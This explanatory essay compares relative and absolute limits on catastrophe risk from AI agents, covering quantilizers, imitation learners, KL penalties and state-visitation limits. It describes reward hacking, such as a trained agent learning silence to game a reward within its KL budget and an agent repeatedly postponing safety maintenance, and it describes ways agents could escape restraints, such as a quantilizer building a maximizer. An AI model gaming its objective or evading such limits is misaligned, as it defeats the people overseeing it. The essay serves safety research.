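# Relative and absolute limits on catastrophe risk from AI agents

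## What is the difference between a relative and an absolute limit on risk?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages, spending money or operating equipment, often without anyone approving each step. Some of these actions can do harm, and a few could conceivably do harm on an enormous scale. People can limit this risk with a relative or an absolute standard. A relative standard compares the agent's risk with that of something else, called the baseline, as in "at most 100 times the risk that a human would pose in the same job". An absolute standard caps the total risk over a stated period without using a baseline, as in "at most one chance in a million per year".

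The distinction is much older than AI. In medicine, an absolute risk is a probability over a given period, and a relative risk is the ratio of two absolute risks, as *A review of risk concepts and models* explains using stroke. Newspapers tend to prefer the ratio. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study carried out with the BBC, starts from press reports that ibuprofen raises the risk of a heart attack by 100%. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing the risk for people who don't take the drug, since doubling a risk may be negligible if it was very low but is alarming if it was high. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical papers, therefore advises researchers to consider translating ratios into absolute risks "for a meaningful time period". In its example, ten years of hormone replacement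 therapy leads to an estimated five additional breast cancers per 1,000 users of oestrogen-only preparations and 19 per 1,000 users of combined preparations.

### One in a million of what, and per what?

A catastrophe here means a very large and irreversible harm, from mass death up to human extinction. Official definitions often start lower. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which regulates the developers of the largest AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI companies. Comparing two limits therefore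 requires checking which event each one covers, even when the numbers are the same. One chance in a million per year might be a strict limit for an accident that kills 60 people but a lax one for human extinction.

Risk usually means a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the word this way, and so does the EU's AI Act. When the severity is fixed in advance, as it is here by the word "catastrophe", only the probability remains. But a probability is always the probability of some event, and people are often vague about which. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain. If the event is "it rains at some point today", the day will more likely than not stay dry. If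 the event is "it is raining at a given minute", rain will fall for about 40% of the day, and the chance of getting wet at some point is close to 100%. Similarly, they point out, the chance that one particular AI interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over all users and days.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy makes 10,000 decisions a year, or slightly more than one an hour. An agent's fleet is all of its copies running at the same time, so this fleet makes 10 million decisions a year. For simplicity, we assume that the risk from each decision is independent of the others. The developer promises that the risk of catastrophe is "one in a million", which could mean any of the following.

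| One in a million per... | Chance of catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| decision | over 99.99% |
| hour that the whole fleet runs | about 1 in 115 |
| copy per year | about 1 in 1,000 |
| fleet per year | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Established industries state their unit for this reason, though they don't all choose the same one. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They add that a shorter period calls for a stricter number because it holds a smaller share of the overall risk. The aviation figure involves no baseline, but it still does not fix a total, because the yearly risk rises with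 the hours flown. A fully absolute standard has to cover everything that happens in a given period.

Vagueness about the unit also lets a company pick whichever reading of probability suits it, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking." For example, a developer whose risk looks high per year can report it per interaction instead.

### A ratio, a difference and a cap

Staying with the fleet of 1,000 copies, suppose that a human doing the same job has one chance in a trillion of causing a catastrophe with each decision. (The figure is invented. Nobody has measured it.) A regulator could then choose among three rules:

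- A ratio: the agent's risk per decision may be at most 100 times the human's, which here means at most 100 in a trillion.
- A difference: the agent's risk per decision may exceed the human's by at most 100 in a trillion. The usual name for this difference is marginal risk, the risk with the system minus the risk at the chosen baseline without it.
- A cap: the whole fleet may have at most one chance in a million of causing a catastrophe in a year.

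The ratio and the difference are both relative standards because both require a baseline. We can compare the large fleet with a small one, a single copy of a cruder agent that makes only 1,000 decisions a year.

| | Limit | Large fleet | Small fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | none | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Risk per decision | none | 50 in a trillion | 500 in a trillion |
| Ratio to the human | 100 | 50: passes | 500: fails |
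| Difference from the human | 100 in a trillion | 49 in a trillion: passes | 499 in a trillion: fails |
| Risk per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000: fails | 1 in 2,000,000: passes |

The large fleet comfortably meets both relative rules but breaks the cap by a factor of 500. The small fleet breaks both relative rules but meets the cap, although each of its decisions is ten times as dangerous. This happens because the relative rules limit the risk of each decision, while the cap limits the total risk in a year, and the large fleet makes far more decisions per year. Even if the large fleet were exactly as careful as the human, it would break the cap, with a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. A human workforce that made 10 million such decisions a year would break it too. Some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the cap, and others as a reason to worry about the workforce.

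The ratio and the difference agree in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If the human's risk were one in a billion, the ratio would allow the agent a risk of one in ten million, while the difference would allow it barely more than the human's. If the human's risk were one in 100 trillion, the ratio would be the stricter rule, and an agent could be 10,000 times as dangerous as the human and still satisfy the difference. Koessler and colleagues prefer the difference where AI worsens an existing risk, because equal percentage increases can cause very unequal harm. For example, a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would add far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

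Stating the relative rules per year and per fleet would make them account for volume, but they would still leave out the existing risk. If a line of work has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe each year, a new system that adds one in ten million will pass almost any difference rule, and the people exposed to that work will face a total risk of slightly more than one in 1,000.

### Compared with what?

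A relative standard is only as definite as its baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, list four that are in use for advanced AI:

- A human on the same task.
- The world at an earlier date, for instance with only the AI models of 2023.
- The developer's own previous model.
- A competitor's model.

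A baseline tied to a past date stays fixed, but one tied to the previous model or a competitor's model changes with every release, and so does any limit that refers to it. It therefore matters a good deal which kind of baseline a developer's safety policy names. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of such policies, found that developers do not consistently specify which they mean.

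Older industries use baselines too. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). This is a ratio rule with the ratio set at one. It works fairly well for trains because earlier trains provide a baseline.

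Some dangers did not exist before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of each scenario first without AI language models and then with them, except for scenarios in which people lose control of the AI itself, because those have no baseline. The three rules give very different results in such cases. A ratio rule would forbid the agent altogether, because one hundred times zero is still zero. The marginal risk is the whole risk, so a limit on the difference becomes a limit on the total. A human baseline is above zero only if it includes the catastrophes that a human in the agent's position could cause by some comparable route.

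### Why anyone would prefer one to the other

The case for relative standards is mostly about measurement. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that replace an existing process. It is more practical to compare the new system with the old one than to score either against true outcomes, which are often delayed, unknowable or too expensive to collect. Comparison can also cancel errors. If a model of some accident overstates the risk tenfold for both human and agent, the ratio between them is still right, although the yearly total is ten times too high. Theorists have also designed agents called quantilizers, which choose at random among the better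 actions a human might take. Their risk provably stays within a fixed multiple of the human's, even if nobody knows what the human's risk is.

The measurement argument applies less clearly to catastrophes. Comparing two systems works well when both make mistakes often enough to count. Neither the human nor the agent has a record of catastrophes, so comparing how often each would cause one relies heavily on theory.

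The case for absolute standards starts from the people at risk, who bear the total risk regardless of how much of it the agent added. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk has come to justify unacceptable risk-taking. It argues that because there are only three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of causing the disaster. The total risk is then 99.2%. Without one of the developers it is still 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example also supports the case for absolute standards, because a company with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe could report a marginal risk of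 about 3 percentage points, and that figure would shrink further if its rivals became more dangerous.

Koessler and colleagues give another reason to state a limit on risk outright: if a company fixes an acceptable level in advance, it is harder for it to decide afterwards that whatever level it reached was acceptable. They acknowledge that estimates of risk from advanced AI are still highly unreliable, and that a hard limit gives companies an incentive to produce low ones. For now, they would therefore let such limits inform decisions but not determine them.

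### Four quantities

Whether a relative limit also keeps the total low depends on four numbers.

- The human risk per decision, *p*, is the probability that one decision by the human baseline leads to catastrophe. In the example it was one in a trillion.
- The multiple, *k*, is the factor by which a relative standard lets the agent's risk exceed the baseline, 100 in the example.
- The volume, *N*, is the number of decisions that all running copies of the agent make in a year, 10 million for the large fleet.
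- The leverage, *L*, is how much likelier an action is to end in catastrophe when the agent takes it than when a human does.

The example left out leverage by giving each agent's true risk per decision. In practice, someone might show that an agent takes a certain dangerous action at most 100 times as often as a person would, then estimate the danger of each action from experience with people. That estimate may be too low for an agent. If a person sends a faulty command to one power station, a colleague may catch it within minutes, but if an agent sends the same command to every station at once, there may be no time to catch it.

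Multiplying the four numbers gives roughly the yearly risk that a relative standard permits, as long as the result is small. With the figures above and a leverage of one, that risk is one in 1,000. With a leverage of ten, it is one in 100, even though the human risk per decision is still one in a trillion.

If an AI agent acts faster, more often and with greater effect than any human, is it enough to promise that it will be at most a fixed number of times as dangerous as a human? If not, what limit on the total risk could replace that promise, and how would anyone hold a single agent to it?

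## What does "at most a fixed multiple of human risk" guarantee?

Jessica Taylor made this promise precise in a 2015 workshop paper that introduced the quantilizer. Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and wanted an alternative to maximizers, agents that always take whichever action scores highest on their stated goal. Maximizers are a problem because designers usually leave something out of the goal. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, adds that greater ability can make this worse, because a smarter system is better at finding loopholes.

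### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a human in its place would take each possible action.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility, the score that each would earn on the stated goal, averaged over the possible outcomes.
3. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed make up a fraction *q* of the human's total probability. If the last action is too big to fit, it counts only the part that fits.
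4. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the human's probabilities.

Suppose an agent has to cut the running costs of a chemical plant and has ten options. One is to switch off the system that shuts the plant down during a gas leak. This would save the most money, and for simplicity we can assume that it always ends in a leak that kills thousands of people. The agent's goal covers only the money. With *q* = 0.1, its choices look like this:

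| Action | Saving | Human | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the leak shutdown system | $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Renegotiate the energy contract | $60,000 | 2.99% | 29.9% |
| Run the furnaces at night | $50,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Buy cheaper packaging | $40,000 | 12% | 20% |
| Reuse waste heat | $30,000 | 15% | 0 |
| Replace old pumps | $25,000 | 20% | 0 |
| Cut overtime | $20,000 | 18% | 0 |
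| Merge delivery routes | $15,000 | 12% | 0 |
| Insulate the pipes | $10,000 | 10% | 0 |
| Change nothing | $0 | 5% | 0 |

The top three actions make up 8% of what the human would do, so the agent takes another 2% from packaging to reach 10%. It then divides each share by 0.1 so that they add up to 100%. A maximizer would switch off the shutdown system every time. The human does it once in 10,000 decisions, and the quantilizer once in 1,000.

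### Why the multiple holds

The factor of ten does not depend on the details of the plant. Let D(a) be the probability that the human takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. If an action lies entirely within the top fraction, Q(a) is exactly D(a)/q. If it lies partly within, Q(a) is smaller, and if it lies outside, Q(a) is zero. So for every action:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now give each action any cost c(a) that is zero or more, multiply both sides by it, and add up over all the actions:

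Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the agent's expected cost, and the right side is 1/*q* times the human's. If *c*(*a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to a catastrophe, then the human's expected cost is *p*, the human risk per decision, and the agent's risk is at most *p*/*q*. The multiple *k* is therefore 1/*q*, which is 10 for *q* = 0.1 and 100 for *q* = 0.01.

The agent reaches this limit only if all the dangerous actions are in the top fraction. If switching off the shutdown system saved only $5,000, that action would fall outside the top fraction, so the quantilizer would never take it and would be safer than the human. But dangerous shortcuts often score well, which is why people worry about maximizers.

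Choosing *q* is a trade between performance and safety. In the plant example, it works out as follows:

| *q* | Multiple | Average saving | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the human) | 1 | $25,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $51,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | $60,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $64,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $100,000 | certain |

Going from the human to *q* = 0.1 doubles the saving. The next two steps add much less, though each multiplies the risk by ten, and after that the agent is a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, warns about this pattern, in which adjusting a parameter seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

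The guarantee also requires that costs can't be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. It applies to the probability of catastrophe, which is never negative. It does not apply to marginal risk measured against doing nothing, because an action that prevents a catastrophe has a negative marginal risk. For example, a plant manager who causes an accident in one decision out of 1,000 and prevents one equally often has a marginal risk of zero. A quantilizer might cause ten times as many accidents and prevent none, so its marginal risk would be positive and exceed any multiple of the manager's.

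### Why its supporters like it

Designers who rely on this guarantee don't have to list the dangers or estimate how bad each one is, because the proof covers every possible harm, including harms nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* compares the guarantee to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

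Designers do need a human who rarely does the disastrous thing. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, defends this assumption by comparing the designer to a teacher. Teachers may forget to warn against some mistakes, but they should not forget the ones they often make themselves. So if the designer leaves a danger out of the goal, the human probably seldom runs into it.

Some other ways of restraining a maximizer do not have this property. An agent that accepts any action above a certain score could still choose to switch off the shutdown system. An agent rewarded both for its score and for resembling a human tends to choose the same action every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that its losses can then be unlimited, because that one action might carry the whole hidden cost. The quantilizer avoids this by choosing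 at random. It is also optimal in the worst case if all we know about the hidden cost is that the human's expected cost is bounded, according to a paraphrase of Taylor's theorem in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers*.

A quantilizer might get around its limits by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that it will avoid doing so if handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how often people build maximizers. Building one is an action like any other, so the quantilizer does it at most 1/*q* times as often as a human would. That limit was more reassuring in 2015 than it is today, when software engineers routinely build agents that pursue goals.

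Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games: Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball. In each game, the agents saw a flawed version of the true score. In Hopper, a simulated creature earned points for leaning forward, but its real task was to keep moving forward without falling. Agents that maximized the flawed score did well on it but badly on the true one, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, only the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 in Hopper did substantially better, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Carey measured game scores, not catastrophes, so these results are better evidence about whether quantilizers are useful than about whether they are safe.

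### Learning what the human would do

Carey's quantilizers had to estimate the base distribution from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games. Any real agent would have to estimate it too, since nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure. The agent keeps a large set of models of the demonstrator. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. If three such models assign an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 5%, the agent takes it with probability 5%. When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities for all the actions add up to less than 100%, and the agent uses the remaining probability to hand the decision to the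 demonstrator.

Their main theorem limits the probability of any bad event over the agent's first *t* steps. Suppose the event would have probability P if the demonstrator acted the whole time. With the published formula slightly rearranged, its probability under the imitator is at most:

S / (27 × [ln(R / ln(1 + R))]³)

where R = ∛(S/P) / 3 and S = t² × A × (24/w + 12) / α³

A is the number of available actions, and w is the weight the imitator initially gives to the correct model of the demonstrator. The designer chooses α. A smaller α makes the imitator consult more models and so ask for help more often.

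This limit is not a fixed multiple, because it depends on P only through logarithms. If an event becomes a thousand times rarer under the demonstrator, the limit falls only slightly, whereas a fixed multiple would fall a thousandfold. The limit also rises with the number of steps.

The limit can also be extremely loose. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator chose from about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. But if we put this example's settings into the formula, with equal starting weight on every model, the limit drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has about 27 billion billion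 zeros after the decimal point. The imitator did far better than its guarantee, which is encouraging about the method, but the formula could not certify that performance.

The theorem has three further conditions:

- The correct model of the demonstrator must be in the set. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic.
- The same action must have the same effect whoever takes it.
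- The imitator must not discard the correct model along the way. The chance of this is at most α/w, or about one in 190 million in the travel example, which is much larger than the one in a trillion that we assumed earlier for a human decision.

In return, the theorem covers everything the agent does, even before it has learned anything about the human, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice from a base distribution that someone has already supplied.

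Later work compares the agent and the human by a difference rather than a ratio. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent with a human mentor and try to shrink the gap between how well the two avoid catastrophe over the whole period. They prove that in general any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the gap and the rate of asking can approach zero over time. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help only in situations unlike those it has already asked about. It learns from the mentor's answers instead of its own results, because nobody observes how likely a catastrophe was, only whether one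 happened.

### Close to the model, but far from the human

Developers of language models use a restraint that resembles quantilization. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which compares each output's probability under the new model with its probability under the base model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, averaged over the new model's outputs. The penalty limits this average, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

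*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to a base model without staying close to the people the model imitates. A careful base model gives a small probability to some actions that a human would never take, because it can't rule them out. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty for departing from it, yet sometimes takes those actions.

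Quantilizers have the same weakness. If a human's true risk is one in a trillion per decision, but the learned base distribution puts it at one in a million, then with *q* = 0.01 the agent's risk can be as high as one in 10,000. This meets the guarantee of at most 100 times the risk under the learned distribution, but it is 100 million times the human's true risk.

Their central theorem concerns how an idealized predictor handles situations that have never come up before. The predictor considers every theory of human behaviour that a computer program could express, and favours the simpler ones. One such theory is that people behave normally until a particular new event happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't rule this out because the event has never happened, so the predictor has to give it some weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize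 its reward, with only a small KL penalty. More data hardly helps, because the size of penalty that is safe to allow grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

To look for something similar in practice, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher who received more reward the more positive a student's replies sounded. Mixtral, a language model from 2023, was both the base model and the student. The agent's KL divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence. After that, the base model also gave silence a high probability, so further silence added almost no divergence.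 With the same total limit, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty replies.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the model. The experiment shows how an agent can use a base model's small errors to get around a limit on drift. However, silence is not a catastrophe, and the theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody could build.

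As a remedy, they propose using the cautious imitator from 2022 as the base model. As long as its set of models still includes the correct one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. An agent that stays within a certain KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the human, and an agent whose probabilities are at most a fixed multiple of the imitator's is also within that multiple of the human's. But the calculation is intractable, and they had no practical approximation to test.

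Another option is to use a second, safe model as the baseline. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this to reduce the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. No output may be more than a fixed factor likelier than it would be under the safe model. This limit is a budget for the whole text, so each new piece uses up some of it and later pieces can use what earlier ones left over. The software can read the safe model's probabilities directly, so the baseline doesn't have to be estimated, but the protection depends on how safe that model is. For copyright, a developer can check what the safe model was trained on. It is much harder to check that a model would almost never suggest something catastrophic.

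*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, raises this difficulty for a quantilizer that uses a language model as its base distribution. The quantilizer would prompt the model for a plan that a good and capable person might come up with, draw many answers and keep the best. With 100 draws, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model. But more draws make it more likely that the winning plan comes from something quite unlike a good person, such as the model playing the part of a deceptive AI. One commenter considered this filtering a fairly minor worry compared with the danger that the training data was unsafe to begin with.

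### What the multiple leaves out

Even with a perfect base distribution, the limit on the agent's risk depends on the human's own risk, which the guarantee doesn't specify. With a multiple of 100, the agent's risk per decision can be as high as one in ten billion if the human's is one in a trillion, or one in 10,000 if the human's is one in a million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that people generally keep the chance of a truly devastating event below 1%. If people ran a 1% risk with each decision, a multiple of 100 would allow the agent to cause a catastrophe every time.

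The human's risk also depends on which humans the base distribution describes. A distribution that covers everybody includes the few people who want to cause a catastrophe. If one person in a million would release a dangerous virus, and doing so scored well on the agent's goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could release it once in 10,000 decisions.

The proof also assumes a leverage of one, because it treats each action as equally harmful whoever takes it. It covers a single decision, whereas the large fleet in the earlier example makes 10 million a year.

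## How fast does the risk grow when the agent acts more often?

In the chemical plant example, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 switches off the leak shutdown system once in 1,000 decisions on average, and the human does so once in 10,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the human has a 9.5% chance of causing a leak at some point, and the quantilizer has a 63% chance, even though its risk in each decision stays within the guaranteed limit of 10 times the human's.

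The risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions the agent makes, provided that no decision changes what a later one can lead to. If the decisions build on one another, the risk can grow much faster.

### Adding up separate decisions

Suppose a fleet makes *N* decisions in a year, and each has a chance of at most *k* × *p* of causing a catastrophe. (We can leave leverage at one for now.) The chance that at least one of two decisions causes a catastrophe is at most the sum of their separate chances. It is less than the sum if both could cause one, because the sum counts that case twice. The same reasoning extends to all *N* decisions:

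P(at least one catastrophe in the year) ≤ k × p × N

Mathematicians call this the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent and each decision is as risky as the rule allows, the exact chance is:

1 − (1 − kp)^N

For a large fleet, the two compare as follows:

| *k* × *p* × *N* | Limit that always holds | Chance if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
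| 0.01 | 1% | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 3 | none | 95% |

At low levels of risk, the simple product is almost exact. Once it reaches one, it no longer rules anything out.

Copies of one model share their flaws, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. For a given risk per decision, this makes a catastrophe in any given year less likely, because failures that tend to happen together fall in fewer years. Only the first failure matters for human extinction, but for smaller disasters a year with a hundred failures would be far worse than a year with one, and the formula doesn't show this. The risk per decision also has to include the chance that every copy has the same hidden flaw. A developer who leaves that out will underestimate *kp* and get the wrong bound.

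### A billion workers and 10,000 copies

Suppose a billion people each make 10,000 decisions a year, and each decision has a one in 10^15 chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer then releases an agent that may be at most 100 times as dangerous per decision as a person. Each of the 10,000 running copies works 1,000 times as fast as a person, making about one decision every three seconds around the clock. These numbers are invented for illustration.

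| | Human workforce | Agent fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers or copies | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Decisions per year, each | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Decisions per year, in total | 10^13 | 10^11 |
| Risk per decision | 10^-15 | at most 10^-13 |
| Risk per year | 1% | at most 1% |

The fleet may therefore be as dangerous as the entire workforce, even though it makes only a hundredth as many decisions and every action met the standard.

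The fleet makes a hundredth as many decisions as the workforce, at up to 100 times the risk per decision, so its limit equals the workforce's own risk. This holds for any value of *p*, the least certain of these numbers, which affects only how large the two risks are. At 1% a year, the workforce alone has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century. With the fleet running at its limit alongside it, the chance that either causes one is 87%.

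The developer could also buy more computers and run a million copies of the agent. The fleet would then make as many decisions as the workforce, and its limit would be 100 times the workforce's risk, which in this example is no limit at all. If the failures were independent and the agent failed as often as the standard allows, the probability of a catastrophe within the year would be 63%. The standard would not reflect this increase in risk, because *k* would still be 100.

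### When one decision leads to another

The arithmetic so far treats each decision separately. Taylor analysed a favourable case of this kind, a series of independent games in which both the score and the hidden cost add up. Because the quantilizer's guarantee holds in each game, its total expected cost is at most 1/*q* times what the human would incur in the same number of games. With *q* = 0.1, the limit is ten times the human's total whether there is one decision or a million, although both totals grow with the number of decisions.

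Many disasters happen only when several things go wrong in turn. Suppose the chemical plant has ten safety devices, any one of which can stop a gas leak. Each month a different device is due for service, and the manager can postpone the service to save money. A device that misses its service stops working. A human manager postpones one service in ten, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The chance that all ten devices fail, and that a leak then kills thousands of people, is one in ten billion.

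If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes the decision each month instead, it postpones every service, because postponing saves the most money and makes up exactly the top 10% of what the human might do. The leak is then certain after ten months. The quantilizer was never more than ten times as likely as the human to postpone in a given month, but it was ten billion times as likely to cause the leak over the ten months.

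In general, the factors multiply, so a sequence of *n* actions can be up to (1/*q*)^*n* times as likely under the quantilizer as under the human. That limit is 10^10 for ten steps at *q* = 0.1, or for five steps at *q* = 0.01. The real increase is often smaller. If the human postponed half of all services, the disaster would already have a one in 1,024 chance, so even an agent certain to cause it would make it only 1,024 times as likely. The factor also grows only with steps that score well on the agent's goal.

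When MIRI announced the quantilizer paper, it noted Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

The union bound still holds for the plant, but *p* must be the human's risk in the situations that the agent actually reaches, which may be far higher than the risk in the situations people normally face. A manager who has nine broken devices and one service left to decide on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with that decision. Human managers almost never get into this position, so it hardly affects their average risk, but the quantilizer gets into it every time.

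A real manager with nine broken devices would probably be alarmed. If managers in that position postponed the last service only once in a million times, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000. A base distribution that takes account of the situation therefore gives some protection. But hardly any managers have been in that position, so a model of human behaviour would have to guess what they would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that such guesses can be badly wrong when a situation has never come up before.

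### Choosing the whole plan at once

A quantilizer can avoid the multiplication by choosing only once. It ranks complete ten-month plans by total saving and picks at random from the best tenth of the plans a human might carry out. The ordinary proof then applies to the whole plan, so the disaster is at most ten times as likely as under the human, or at most one in a billion. In this example, the agent postpones just under three services on average, compared with one for the human and all ten for the quantilizer that decides month by month.

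Carey's computer games take many steps, so each "action" in the theory has to be a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do at every point in the game. In practice, Carey's quantilizers learned from the recorded games with the highest scores, which left little data. The best hundredth of the recordings was about 38 games for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball.

Planning as a whole also gives up most of the improvement over the human, and the loss grows with the length of the plan. In the example of the plant's ten ways of cutting costs, the human saves an average of $25,000 per decision. Suppose the agent makes many such decisions, all independent, and keeps *q* at 0.1.

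| Decisions planned together | Average saving per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | $51,000 |
| 100 | $27,300 |
| 10,000 | $25,200 |

The saving falls because good and bad decisions average out over a long series. A human often makes one excellent decision but almost never makes 100 in a row, so the best tenth of 100-decision series is only slightly better than a typical one. Loosening the limit to a multiple of 1,000 doesn't help much, since the average saving with 100 decisions is still only about $29,400.

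The limit also applies to good outcomes. If a human researcher has a one in a billion chance of finding a cure for some disease in a year's work, an agent that quantilizes over whole years with a multiple of 100 has at most a one in ten million chance. People who want AI to do what no human could will find this unacceptable. They could let the agent quantilize each step separately, which would make a cure much more likely, but would also make a long chain of mistakes much more likely.

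### Limiting how often the agent reaches each situation

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, developed an option between single steps and whole plans. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists the posts. Kosoy's agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action affects which state comes next. In the plant, a state could be the list of devices currently out of order. The hidden harm depends on the state and adds up over time.

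For each state *s*, let H(s) be the share of its time that the human would spend there, and A(s) the share that the agent spends there, with later moments counting for less. Kosoy showed that the agent with the best guaranteed result is the one that maximizes:

average reward − η × (the largest value of A(s) / H(s) over all states)

The designer chooses η, which sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a higher ratio. If the largest ratio is ten, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times the human's, by the same argument as for a single choice. But the ratio now includes the effects of all the agent's earlier actions. An agent that postponed every service would spend far more time with ten broken devices than a human would, and the formula would penalize it even though each postponement looked ordinary.

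This gives the agent more freedom than quantilizing over whole plans does. It may follow a sequence of actions that no human has followed, as long as it doesn't spend too much time in states that humans rarely reach. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The method is hard to apply, though, because the designer has to know how every action leads from one state to another, and the description of a state has to include whatever makes it dangerous. If the plant's software recorded only which device was due for service this month, the state with nine broken devices would look the same as the state with none. Recording the entire history would solve this, but then each state would correspond to one sequence of events, and the method would lose much of its advantage over whole plans.

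Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested a related idea in simulations, including one of a diabetes patient whose insulin doses the agent controlled. The agent's flawed goal gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent could stay close to the base policy, giving only slightly less insulin in each dose, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee that an agent does at least as well as the base policy on the true goal, but a penalty on how often the agent reaches each state can.

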